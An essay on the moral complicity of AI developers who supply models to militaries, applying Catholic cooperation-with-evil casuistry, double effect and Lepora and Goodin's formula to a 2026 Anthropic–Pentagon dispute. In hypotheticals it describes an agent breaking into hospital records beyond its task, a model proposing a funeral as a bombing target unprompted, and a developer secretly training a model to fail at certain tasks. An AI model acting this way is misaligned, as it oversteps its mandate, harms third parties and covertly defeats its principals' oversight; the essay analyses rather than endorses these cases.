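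The simplest answer is that the model is a tool, like a burglar's crowbar, and what it does is the act of the operator, who sets the goal, starts the model and wants the result. This is right in most cases, and it ensures that some person is accountable for what the model does. An analyst who asks for a list of protesters' addresses can't blame the software for supplying it.

The answer works less well for steps the operator did not choose. Suppose an officer tells an agent to find a rebel commander, and the agent breaks into a hospital's records in the process. The officer is answerable for setting it loose without limits, as the owner of a fighting dog would be. But the officer did not choose the break-in, and may reasonably question the developer about it, as the dog's owner might question its trainer.

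The case for holding the developer responsible starts from the fact that a language model, unlike a crowbar, refuses some requests, largely because of how its developer trained it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training to shape Claude's values and behaviour, recommends imagining all the people who might send the same message, so that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". For example, some tasks may be so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million would do harm. A developer that settles such policies in advance is like a shopkeeper who gives the staff standing orders about whom to serve. According to Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), commercial models usually supply military targeting information on request, though the testers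 did not establish how effective the models would be in a real weapon.

This view overstates how much control developers have. Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Customers can retrain a model, and users can lie to it. The constitution reasonably places at least part of the responsibility on a user who gives false reasons to get help.

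The view would also, implausibly, make the developer the author of every threat and love poem its model wrote. A gunmaker builds in a disposition too, because the gun fires whenever someone pulls the trigger, but that does not make each shooting the gunmaker's act. Defenders of the view could reply that, unlike a gun, a model can be trained to recognise and decline an obviously murderous request. That is true, and a developer that omits this training is at fault for supplying an unsafe product or cooperating too closely, but the murder is still the user's act.

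A third group of writers assigns the act to the whole chain. In the 2016 article *Faultless Responsibility*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi discusses harms that networks of people and programs cause through individually harmless steps. He proposes that every agent whose step causally mattered should by default bear full responsibility, whatever that agent intended.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) extends the chain back through the model. Singhal, a computer scientist, argues that a model's judgement comes from many people, including the writers of its training data, the raters who compared its answers, the people who wrote documents such as Claude's constitution, and the staff who decide which test results call for extra safeguards. He borrows a comparison from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who pointed out that a speed bump keeps slowing drivers long after the engineer has gone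 home. Latour also rejected both "guns kill people" and "people kill people", because a person with a gun can do things that neither could do alone. Singhal concludes that a company which says its model "went rogue" is describing a gap in human judgement as though a machine had acted by itself. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has installed a conscience in the model. The model has only the information that reaches it, and cannot independently establish what the customer is doing.

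The best objection to the chain view is that it may spread blame so widely that nobody is really to blame. Thousands of people are paid to rank chatbots' answers. A student who marked one reply as politer than another helped to form a model that may later be used to pick a target for an attack, but it would be absurd to call that student complicit in a massacre. Floridi can accept this example because the kind of responsibility he describes does not imply fault. It determines who in a network must help repair the harm and prevent the next one. Complicity does imply fault, so Floridi's rule cannot show who is complicit.

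Singhal avoids the absurdity by holding people and institutions to account "each according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". This is sensible, but it again raises the casuist's questions about what each helper knew and how much depended on the help. The student didn't know about the target and could not have prevented anything.

The three views are easier to reconcile if one asks what each person chose. The operator chose the goal, the developer chose how to train the model to respond to such goals, and the integrator chose which tools and data the model could reach. A casuist can judge each choice without deciding which single person "did" what the model did. If the agent breaks into the hospital's records, the integrator who gave it access to outside networks may be closer to the break-in than the operator or the developer.

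On this approach, the developer's own act is training and supplying the model, which is mediate help even when the model's output becomes part of the wrong. But a developer that runs the model itself, knows what the customer is doing with it and lets the customer continue is in the same position as the bureau, because it keeps its machines on the work as the bureau keeps its clerks on it.

A model can also propose a wrong that the operator had not thought of, and the manuals would not call this cooperation. For Grisez, a cooperator joins in something that another person started, while someone who commands or counsels a wrong leads others into it, which is a separate fault. Suppose an officer asks a model to find ammunition depots and it adds a funeral that enemy commanders will attend. If the officer bombs the mourners, the plan began with the model, but no person counselled it unless the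 developer or integrator built the model to look for such gatherings. If neither did, the developer's fault is careless design, and the officer is to blame for adopting the suggestion.

### Direct and facilitated harm in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution states that "direct harms are generally considered worse than facilitated harms", which come about through a third party's free actions. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have behaved wrongly. The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user asks it to do, just as people blame a financial adviser more for making bad investments unprompted than for making them on a client's instructions.

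A casuist would agree with most of this. The wrongdoer normally bears more blame than the helper, and another person's free choice makes the help mediate, or indirect. The stricter standard for unprompted behaviour also fits the funeral case, because nobody asked for that suggestion.

The locksmith comparison is flawed because it changes two things at once. The teacher does not enter the house, and the lesson is general, fitting thousands of doors. A locksmith who opens one particular door for a waiting burglar does not enter either, but he is far closer to the burglary than the teacher is. The term "facilitated harm" covers both the teacher and this locksmith. It also covers everything a targeting model might do while a person approves each strike, from summarising the weather to identifying the family to bomb.

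Anthropic's constitution lists "proximate cause" among the considerations that affect how much a harm should weigh, but it uses the term to separate causing a harm from assisting a human who causes it. The manual writers used "proximate" to distinguish one helper from another. The constitution does treat more specific help as worse, though not in the passage about other people's free choices. It recommends answering a general question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but being more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas.

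A larger difference is that the constitution mostly treats closeness as a cost to weigh against benefits such as education or business value. A casuist rules out formal cooperation before weighing anything. The constitution also has absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, but it defines them by the type and scale of the harm. They cover attacks on power grids and weapons capable of mass casualties, but don't mention choosing targets for ordinary bombs. The two methods would still agree in many cases. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse a user who asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, and no casuist would find a proportionate reason to help him.

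One comparison in the constitution puts the model much closer to the wrong than a lockpicking teacher is. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to go along, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Its example is a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. A soldier who does fire takes part in the wrong act itself.

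The comparison also shows how automation can bring a developer closer to wrongdoing without any change in what it sells. If forty clerks once compiled a ministry's lists of dissidents, any of them could have refused, leaked the lists or worked slowly. A model that does their work removes those choices, so fewer people's decisions separate the developer's contribution from the arrests. A developer that supplies such a model has some duty to make up for the lost chances to refuse.

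The constitution tells Claude that it need not act as though it were the last line of defence, because Anthropic and its customers have other safeguards. That assurance applies less well to military networks, since Anthropic had no way of blocking a request on the Department's copies of Claude. The constitution also applies to Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised models, which it doesn't name, don't fully fit it. Nobody can therefore infer from the constitution how a military version will respond. A developer that hands over a model it won't be able to supervise should train it on the assumption that nothing else will stop a bad request.

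## Is help excused if others would give it, or if refusing costs too much?

A developer whose help comes close to a wrong can still argue that the customer would have got the same help elsewhere, or that refusing would have cost too much. The manual writers accepted both excuses within limits. Rubio (2017), in *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, quotes the rule of one of them, Thomas Slater, that the more indispensable the help, the graver the reason it needs. Slater thought a shop clerk could sell something that a customer might misuse if refusing would cause the clerk a serious loss, especially when the customer could easily buy it elsewhere. Availability elsewhere therefore strengthens the clerk's excuse but doesn't remove the need for a serious loss.

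### Was Claude necessary?

In early 2026 Claude's help to the military looked *necessary* rather than *contingent* (help that others would supply), since Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the military's classified networks. Michael, the under secretary who argued the Department's side of the dispute, later admitted that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

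But officers chose targets long before language models existed, and Central Command could have struck any particular building without Claude. AI seems to matter most for speed. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Sankar sells the software, so his figures probably overstate the gain. Even by his figures, 14 teams of 50 planners, starting a day apart, could have planned 1,000 strikes a day without AI, and the Pentagon could surely find 700 planners. Claude greatly reduced the labor needed, but it was hardly necessary in the strict sense.

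Some wrongs also depend on the software more than others. An army needs little help to bomb one forbidden target, but it depends on the software much more when it attacks more places than anyone can check.

Whatever necessity there was did not last. On 6 March the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling small AI firms in April, and by June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. It missed the September deadline, but on 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago". A month later Sankar said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, but nobody has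 produced evidence of a serious gap.

So Anthropic's help became replaceable within months, largely because its rivals signed. A developer that takes over from one that refused can't excuse itself simply by saying the help was available anyway, because it is one of the companies making that help available. OpenAI signed hours after Anthropic's deadline, when only xAI had agreed to fill the gap. The companies that joined in May had a better claim that their refusal would have changed little.

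### "If we don't, somebody else will"

Suppose a developer expects that an army will get a target-ranking model from a rival within days. If the developer refuses to supply one, the army bombs the same people. The developer loses its fee and any say in how the army uses the model, and some of its staff may lose their jobs. If the rival is less careful, more people die, so the people being bombed would prefer the careful developer as the army's supplier. On this view, refusing keeps the developer's conscience clear but leaves those people worse off.

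Anyone who cares about the victims should take seriously the argument that a rival would give the same help anyway. It cannot excuse formal cooperation. For material cooperation, it depends on the prediction that the rival will help just as soon and on the view that only outcomes matter, and philosophers have attacked both.

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) discusses the general excuse in its title. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, and so plainly harms somebody. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that a person who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable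 harm is responsible for a hundredth of it. By this reasoning, a dozen companies that each supply a small part of a system for hunting dissidents can't all claim to have done nothing.

Glover's example, in which a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred plates, deals better with small contributions than with replaceable ones. If one bandit had stayed at home, his hundred beans would have stayed on the plates. But if a developer refuses help that a rival would give, the wrongdoer still gets it. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he had to accept that "someone else would do it" is sometimes a valid excuse when the result really is fixed.

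Bernard Williams, in his contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), described a case in which refusing a job would give it to someone worse. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, it will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. Judged by consequences, George should accept, but Williams thought he would probably be right to refuse. Williams held that people are specially responsible for their own actions, and that a theory that treats George merely as a channel between other people's projects and the best available result ignores his convictions.

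This is harder to say of a company, because its shareholders and managers change and few people would regret its loss of integrity. But the engineers who would have to build the model are in exactly George's position. Williams also did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

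Christopher Kutz, whose work Barrera borrows, starts from the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, so no single crew made a noticeable difference. As Farrell summarises him, Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective action is accountable for the harm it does, whether or not their own part changed anything. A crew member is accountable if he meant to do his share of the raid, even if he did not want civilians to die. This account fits engineers embedded with a targeting cell very well, but not the maker of a general chatbot who has not joined anyone's project.

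The American philosopher Gregory Mellema reaches a similar verdict about individual sales. According to *An ethical defense of safer supply*, he holds that a person who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere or used a kitchen knife.

These arguments show that a replaceable helper can still be to blame, but not that replaceability is irrelevant. On that point, Slater's clerk seems a better guide than Kutz. If refusing would save someone, that is a strong additional reason to refuse.

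### Putting numbers on a refusal

Developers rarely know that a rival will step in at once. *Let Them Eat Plants!*, a paper about diet, lists several grounds for holding one consumer responsible for harms that millions cause together. One, credited to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is that each purchase has some chance, however small, of changing the outcome. A developer's decision to help or refuse likewise has some chance of changing the outcome.

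Suppose an army is fighting an unjust war that will last another 200 days, and a targeting model would let it kill ten more civilians a day (these figures are invented). If the developer supplies the model now, 2,000 more civilians will die. If it refuses, a rival may supply one later.

| If the developer refuses (invented figures) | Expected extra deaths if it helps | Expected extra deaths if it refuses | Effect of refusing |
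|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is 70% likely to supply an equal model after 60 days | 2,000 | 980 | 1,020 fewer deaths |
| A rival is 99% likely to supply an equal model after 2 days | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 fewer deaths |
| A rival is 99% likely to supply a cruder model after 2 days, killing 11 a day | 2,000 | 2,156 | 156 more deaths |

When the rival is slow, refusing prevents about half of the deaths, even though the rival will probably step in. Of the 1,020 deaths avoided, 600 come from the chance that no rival ever steps in and 420 from the delay. Even when a replacement is almost certain and almost immediate, refusing saves about forty people. When people say that somebody else will do it, the truth is usually that somebody else will probably do it a bit later, and the difference in deaths can be large.

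In the last case, refusing makes things worse, so the excuse can work. But companies are prone to overestimate how crude their rivals are, and a difference of one death a day is enough to change whether refusing makes things worse or better.

The terms of withdrawal also matter. If the developer in the illustration keeps its model running for 60 days while the army looks for another, refusing saves 420 people instead of 1,020. Similarly, the Department kept Claude during the phase-out, so Anthropic's refusal caused none of the delay that an abrupt withdrawal would have caused. The illustration assumes an unjust war, and people dispute whether the Iran war is unjust, but a phase-out has the same effect either way.

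### Double effect and the weight of reasons

Help that makes a wrong more likely may still be permissible if there is a good enough reason for it. Catholic writers usually explain this by the principle of *double effect*, which they trace to Aquinas's argument that a person may fight off an attacker, even if the attacker dies, provided he means to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. Later writers expanded this into four conditions. The act must be good or morally neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad. Under these conditions, a pilot may sometimes bomb an arms factory knowing that people living nearby will die, but may never bomb their homes to frighten the government into surrender.

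Barrera, in *Market Complicity and Christian Ethics*, treats double effect as a companion to the principle of cooperation, and Farrell regards it as already implicit there. In cooperation, the bad effect is another person's wrong. Suppose that a developer sells an army a translation model. The army uses it to hand out food in an occupied town, but also to question prisoners, whom it beats. Translating is harmless in itself. The developer wants people to get the food and wants its fee, and the beatings are not its means to either. Whether the sale is permissible then depends on whether the developer has a proportionate reason for it. If its only reason is the fee, it should stop. If thousands of people would go hungry if it stopped, and the army would otherwise beat prisoners with a human interpreter, it may have a proportionate reason to continue. But if it can supply a version for the food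 depots and keep the model out of the cells, it loses that reason, because it can get the good without the harm.

The manual writers were stricter about help that hurts a third party than about help that lets an adult sin in private. The German theologian Bernard Häring, whom Rubio discusses, allowed help that unjustly damages someone else only to prevent greater damage to others or to the helper. He had lived through the Second World War, and he noted that people had used "I had no choice" to defend the worst crimes. Under Häring's rule, revenue alone could never justify a developer's contribution to unjust strikes.

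### Four reasons for supplying an army

Developers and their defenders usually begin by citing national defence, which is an important good. People have a right to be protected from attack, and helping an army to defend them justly isn't cooperation in wrongdoing. National defence can also justify help that will foreseeably be misused to some extent. A company that supplies missile-warning software need not withdraw because a few officers may misuse it. But national defence justifies only the help that defence requires. An army does not need to track journalists to shoot down missiles, so a developer can supply the warning system and refuse to help with the tracking.

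A developer that says a rival would supply the model anyway also concedes that the country's defence does not depend on its help. It can use replaceability to excuse wrongful uses and national defence to justify legitimate ones only if the two kinds of use need different things. In February 2026 Anthropic had its strongest reason to serve, because the Department had nothing else as good on its classified networks. It also had its strongest reason to insist on limits, because its refusal might have had some effect. Both reasons were weaker by October.

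A developer may also say that it can do more good by staying involved than by refusing. The moralist Gerald Kelly made this argument about nurses in 1958. He thought the good a Catholic nurse could do in a non-Catholic hospital "more than compensates for occasional and unavoidable material cooperation in evil". But he also asked how often she had to assist, how hard it would be to find another post, and whether her protest would have any effect, so a developer that never protests cannot appeal to his argument.

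The evidence on influence is mixed. Anthropic insisted on two limits and lost its place, while OpenAI won an amendment to its contract within three days. A developer that relies on influence should write down, before signing, what it expects to change and by when. If nothing has changed by that date, it should stop using influence as a reason.

The hope of fewer civilian deaths fits Häring's rule best, because it sets the lives of some potential victims against those of others. AI might well spare people by noticing that a barracks has become a clinic, but the death toll also depends on the number of strikes. If a model halves the number of civilians killed per strike and the army then carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Sankar told his interviewer that AI does not pick the targets, but by his own figures, one person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours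 has a little over fourteen seconds for each. A developer that justifies its help by the hope of fewer civilian deaths should ask for counts of strikes and civilian deaths before and after the army adopted its model. Without them it can only guess whether it has saved anyone, and the strike on the Minab school is a reason not to be optimistic.

The firm's survival is the weakest of the four, but it has some weight. Manual writers let servants and factory workers weigh the loss of a job, and a company's collapse would end many jobs. But software engineers at a leading AI company can usually find other work, unlike a valet whom nobody would hire without a reference. Often, refusing would threaten only the company's growth. Executives sometimes add that if their careful firm fails, careless ones will lead the field, but this repeats the argument from influence and needs the same evidence.

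### The label and the threat to compel

Anthropic faced more than the loss of a customer. The "supply chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company to supply its model. Both threats were duress. The threat to compel also reflected how necessary Claude then seemed, since the Department had little reason to compel a supplier it could easily replace.

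If Anthropic had given in, duress would have been a real excuse, certainly a better one than a servant's fear of savage looks. The label threatened its reputation and, in the form Hegseth first announced, its business with every military contractor. But the excuse would have depended on what Anthropic then helped to do. Fear of the label might justify granting a broad licence that the Department would probably use lawfully and decently, but it could not justify helping with a massacre, because no one may save a company by helping to kill people. Anthropic could also turn to lawyers and courts, which the servant could not, and it won back much of its business.

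If government officials seized Anthropic's model, the company would not be cooperating, since it would have done nothing. If they ordered its engineers to adapt the model, the engineers would still be acting, and John Paul II denied that any law can justify formal cooperation. For material cooperation, a legal order is a strong reason to comply, but the company could still limit its help to what the order required and challenge the order in court.

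Anthropic acted under duress after 27 February, since Trump's threats over the transition meant that its help during the phase-out was not fully voluntary. One could reply that Anthropic had put itself in this position by handing over copies that it could not switch off. Someone who joins a gang and is later threatened by its boss has a weaker excuse than a stranger the boss threatens. But an American company had little reason to expect a label normally meant for suspected foreign proxies. Anthropic can more fairly be blamed for losing control of the copies, which it could foresee, than for failing to predict the threats.

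### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor and ethicist, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a secular way to combine these considerations in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they calculate blame for complicity as follows:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness and BF is the badness of the wrong. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. If any of these is missing, RF is zero, but a helper who didn't know and could and should have found out is treated as having known. CF, the contribution factor, covers how central and how close the help was to the wrong, whether the helper could undo it, when it was given, and how far the helper made the plan or followed it. SP is the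 extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. georgia15's notes on the book's sixth chapter, in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, give the same four factors.

Lepora and Goodin use "complicit" more broadly than most people do. They consider a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint complicit but not to blame, because her act was not voluntary. They also treat replaceability as a matter of degree. Help is *essential* if, in every similar situation, the wrong could not have happened without it, and *potentially essential* if it was needed for some of the ways the wrong might have happened. A second sniper, waiting in case the first one misses, is potentially essential, and so is a developer whose rivals could have stepped in.

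In a hypothetical case, an army fighting a war of conquest gets a developer's general model through an integrator and uses it to rank targets. The developer learns this from good reporting, which the army denies, and keeps providing the model. The scores below are invented, and each factor runs from 0 to 1, so the most blame possible is 2. Voluntariness and knowledge of contributing each score 1, and knowledge of the wrong scores 0.8, so their product, RF, is 0.8.

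| Version of the case (invented scores) | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals could replace the developer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Nobody could replace it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rivals could replace it, and the government threatens it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Rivals could replace it, and it partly shares the army's aims | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

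The totals mean little by themselves, since someone else might reasonably score the contribution at 0.3 or 0.6, but comparing them is useful. Having rivals reduces the developer's blame without removing it, and a threat reduces it further. Sharing the army's aims more than doubles the blame.

The second half of the formula oddly leaves out how bad the wrong is, so a developer that half-shares the aim of a petty fraud gets the same extra 0.4 as one that half-shares the aim of a massacre. Anyone using the formula would have to include that in the score for shared purpose. The formula also applies only to people who contributed something, because otherwise a bystander who approved of the massacre would get a score for complicity.

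Lepora and Goodin would not score every developer this way. They count people who adopt a wrongful plan and carry out part of it as joint wrongdoers, which is worse than being complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. A developer that tunes a model for such a regime would probably be a joint wrongdoer too.

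Duress also affects how blame is divided between a helper and whoever threatened them. In an example that georgia15 reproduces, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Likewise, a government that forced a developer to help with an unjust strike would bear much of the blame that would otherwise fall on the developer.

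Lepora and Goodin differ most deeply from the casuists on help given for a good reason. The casuists hold that justified material cooperation is not wrong, while Lepora and Goodin think it remains wrong to some extent even when it is the right thing to do overall, as when an aid agency feeds a warlord's men because otherwise the refugees would starve. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) draw a practical conclusion for doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. A complicit doctor owes some response, such as challenging the practice or reducing her own part in it, and whether she is to blame overall depends partly on that response. This seems right for developers too. A company with good reasons to supply an army at war is still partly answerable when the army misuses its model, and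 it should respond.

### Is the method too forgiving?

Rubio, a Catholic ethicist, thinks that the manual writers excused too much. She cites the moralist Heribert Jone, who taught that a person must make real sacrifices for someone in extreme need whom he meets, but not for a whole country in famine, because even giving away everything would not end the famine. Rubio sees the same thinking in the manuals' treatment of cooperation, where writers were often more tolerant if the sin would happen anyway and paid little attention to large evils such as unjust war. Excusing people because they are replaceable would excuse almost everyone who profits from a large wrong, since almost nobody is indispensable to one.

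Rubio turns to womanist theologians, who begin from the experience of black women. One of them, Shawn Copeland, tells the story of Linda Brent, an enslaved woman who fled her master's sexual abuse and hid for seven years in a tiny garret, where she could hear her children. Rubio concludes that people tied to a grave wrong should worry less about their own moral purity and more about resisting the wrong, from inside if they cannot leave.

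Farrell defends the method, arguing that people are responsible only for harms they could foresee and avoid, and that shoppers can't investigate everything they buy. He thinks the rich should help the poor out of solidarity, without having to believe that they caused the poverty. This defence works well for shoppers but poorly for a developer with one government customer, a signed contract and staff on the customer's premises. Rubio herself keeps the manuals' framework, because saying that everyone is complicit in everything can excuse each individual. The framework also has a stricter rule about third parties, so it judges help with bombs more harshly than help with wedding cakes.

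Her best point is that a company that can negotiate with a defence department, sue it and publish its refusal deserves less leniency than the manual writers gave. They were lenient because they assumed the helper was a servant or factory hand who needed the job and could not change the rules of the workplace. If such a company stays for a proportionate reason, it should also press its customer for casualty counts, refuse particular tasks, and tell the public as much as the law allows.

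## May a developer leave it to the government to judge what is wrong?

A company that asks an army for casualty counts and refuses to help with some of its tasks is judging how that army fights. Many officials, and some developers, think a supplier should not do this. But a developer can be complicit only if someone else has done wrong, and governments at war rarely admit wrongdoing, so the developer has to decide whether to rely on its own judgement or the government's.

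Trusting the government doesn't change whether a war, or a strike in it, is wrong. A developer that trusts a defence minister and helps him wage an unjust war is still helping to do wrong, though it may not be to blame if it had good reason to trust him.

### Why a developer might defer

The usual argument for leaving this judgment to the government appeals to democracy, since voters can remove a president who starts a bad war but can't remove the head of an AI company. According to Axios, Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company object to individual uses of its product. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as writing that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

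Governments also know more than developers. An intelligence agency may have intercepted orders showing why a warehouse is dangerous, while the developer has only read about the explosion in a newspaper. A developer that interferes out of ignorance could get people killed. Judge Katsas, as quoted by Reuters, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

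OpenAI has publicly adopted much of this view. According to an anonymous source in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, Altman told employees that they might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". In answers on X, collected in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he wrote "We trust their authority" and said that OpenAI would turn its service off if the government broke the agreed rules, but not because it disagreed with a legal military decision.

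Even Altman does not defer completely to the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he pledged OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". If Congress and the courts allowed it, he would be putting his own reading of the Constitution above theirs.

The contract terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also leave the judgment partly to the government. OpenAI says the terms hold the Department to the surveillance and weapons rules that existed at signing, even if the government later changes those rules. But the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Department's own rules largely determine what OpenAI has banned. OpenAI thinks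 fully autonomous weapons are ruled out anyway because its models run only in the cloud.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a harsher argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery essay published shortly after the bombing of Iran began. He quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asks whether elected leaders or executives should regulate the military. Luckey also points out that limits are hard to define. For example, is a carrier group defensive if it sits off the coast of a country that considers it a threat?

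Thompson agrees with Luckey, but his own argument is about power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson argues, the American government cannot tolerate a private company that keeps the final say over how it is used. In his view, unless the company accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

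This may be a good prediction, but it doesn't show that a developer ought to defer to the government. A gangster who threatens to burn down a shop gives the owner a reason to pay, but not a duty to. Thompson makes a better point about the future, which is that a company with sole control of something as powerful as nuclear weapons would be dangerous even if its managers had excellent values.

### Why lawful does not mean right

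Voters' control over a government is a weaker reason for a developer to defer to it when the people harmed can't vote. Before 1865, a blacksmith in Virginia could lawfully make shackles for slaveholders under laws passed by elected officials, but the people who wore the shackles had no vote. Foreign civilians have no vote in the country that bombs them either. Mass surveillance at home raises a different problem, because it can frighten the journalists and opposition politicians who tell voters what their government is doing. A developer can't justify helping a government weaken voters' control by saying that voters control the government.

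The law can also be out of date. In the statement that Stratechery reproduces, Amodei points out that American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. That mattered less when people had to read the records, but AI can combine them into a file on every citizen. Thompson is also uncomfortable with this. He thinks many old safeguards worked only because they were hard to get around, and he wants new laws.

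McGuire (2026), a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley and former technology executive, agrees that Congress must ultimately set the limits, but he thinks a company may keep its own limits until then. This seems right, because a company can reverse its refusal once Congress has acted, but a government that has already built the files may not give them up. McGuire goes too far in calling Anthropic's two limits "moral absolutes", since National Catholic Register's *Anthropic's Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate* quotes Amodei as saying that he is not "categorically against fully autonomous weapons".

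Finally, AI companies sell in many countries. If the government always decided what was wrong, a developer could help any dictator's secret police without doing wrong. Defenders of deference would reasonably reply that only accountable governments deserve it. But the developer then has to judge whether a government is accountable, so it still relies partly on its own judgement.

### Declining and controlling

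Thompson describes Anthropic as insisting on "controlling the U.S. military". But a seller who won't supply something usually leaves the customer free to make it, buy it elsewhere or do without it. Surveillance laws mostly set out what the government may do, and don't oblige private companies to help. If elected leaders want to compel a company to help, they can pass a law requiring it and defend that law in court.

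Even some of the government's supporters accept that a company may refuse to work for it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, criticises Judge Lin's decision but grants that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which the military depends. This distinction is hard to apply because a supplier has several options between declining a job and controlling the customer.

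| What the developer does | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|
| Declines the job | Look for another supplier |
| Sells with written limits | Reject the limits, or get the excluded uses elsewhere |
| Withdraws after giving notice | Arrange a replacement |
| Cuts off the service during an operation | Perhaps nothing in time |
| Secretly trains the model to fail at certain tasks | Nothing, until it discovers the fault |

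Anthropic wanted written limits. In the D.C. Circuit case, however, Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the Department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the word required deception, and that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

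Henderson's view makes more moral sense, because a customer that knows the limits can plan around them. Katsas has a point, since a developer trains every new version and the customer can't be sure what that version will refuse. But OpenAI has the same power. Its head of national security partnerships stressed that the company controls how its models are trained and which requests they refuse, and the Department signed with OpenAI anyway.

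Refusing to help a government comes closest to controlling what the government does when nobody else can do the job, as was nearly true of Claude in February 2026. The refusal then works partly as a veto. This is awkward for a conscientious developer, because refusing is also most likely to prevent a wrong in such cases.

### Vitoria on doubtful wars

Theologians were arguing about how far to trust a ruler's reasons for war long before AI. In 1539, the Spanish Dominican Francisco de Vitoria lectured on the question while discussing Spain's conquests in the Americas. In *The Second Relectio*, he held that a subject convinced that a war is unjust may not fight in it, even on his prince's orders, because no one can authorise the killing of innocent people. This applied even if the subject was mistaken.

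Vitoria let ordinary subjects serve without investigating, provided they weren't convinced the war was unjust. He reasoned that a prince can't explain every decision to everyone, and that common people could not stop an unjust war even if they recognised one. But anyone admitted to the royal council, whether summoned or volunteering, had to examine the reasons for war, because good advice might prevent an unjust one. Ordinary soldiers could not always plead ignorance either, since the injustice might be too plain to miss. Otherwise, he argued, ignorance would excuse the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders.

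Vitoria thought that subjects who doubted whether a war was just could still follow their prince into it if it was offensive, and had to if it was defensive. Adrian of Utrecht, later Pope Adrian VI, thought they should not serve, because they risked committing a mortal sin. Vitoria replied that someone can doubt whether a war is just without doubting whether he should serve in it, much as a court officer may doubt a verdict but know that he must carry it out. He also thought refusal was the more dangerous mistake, since subjects who held back might betray their country to its enemies.

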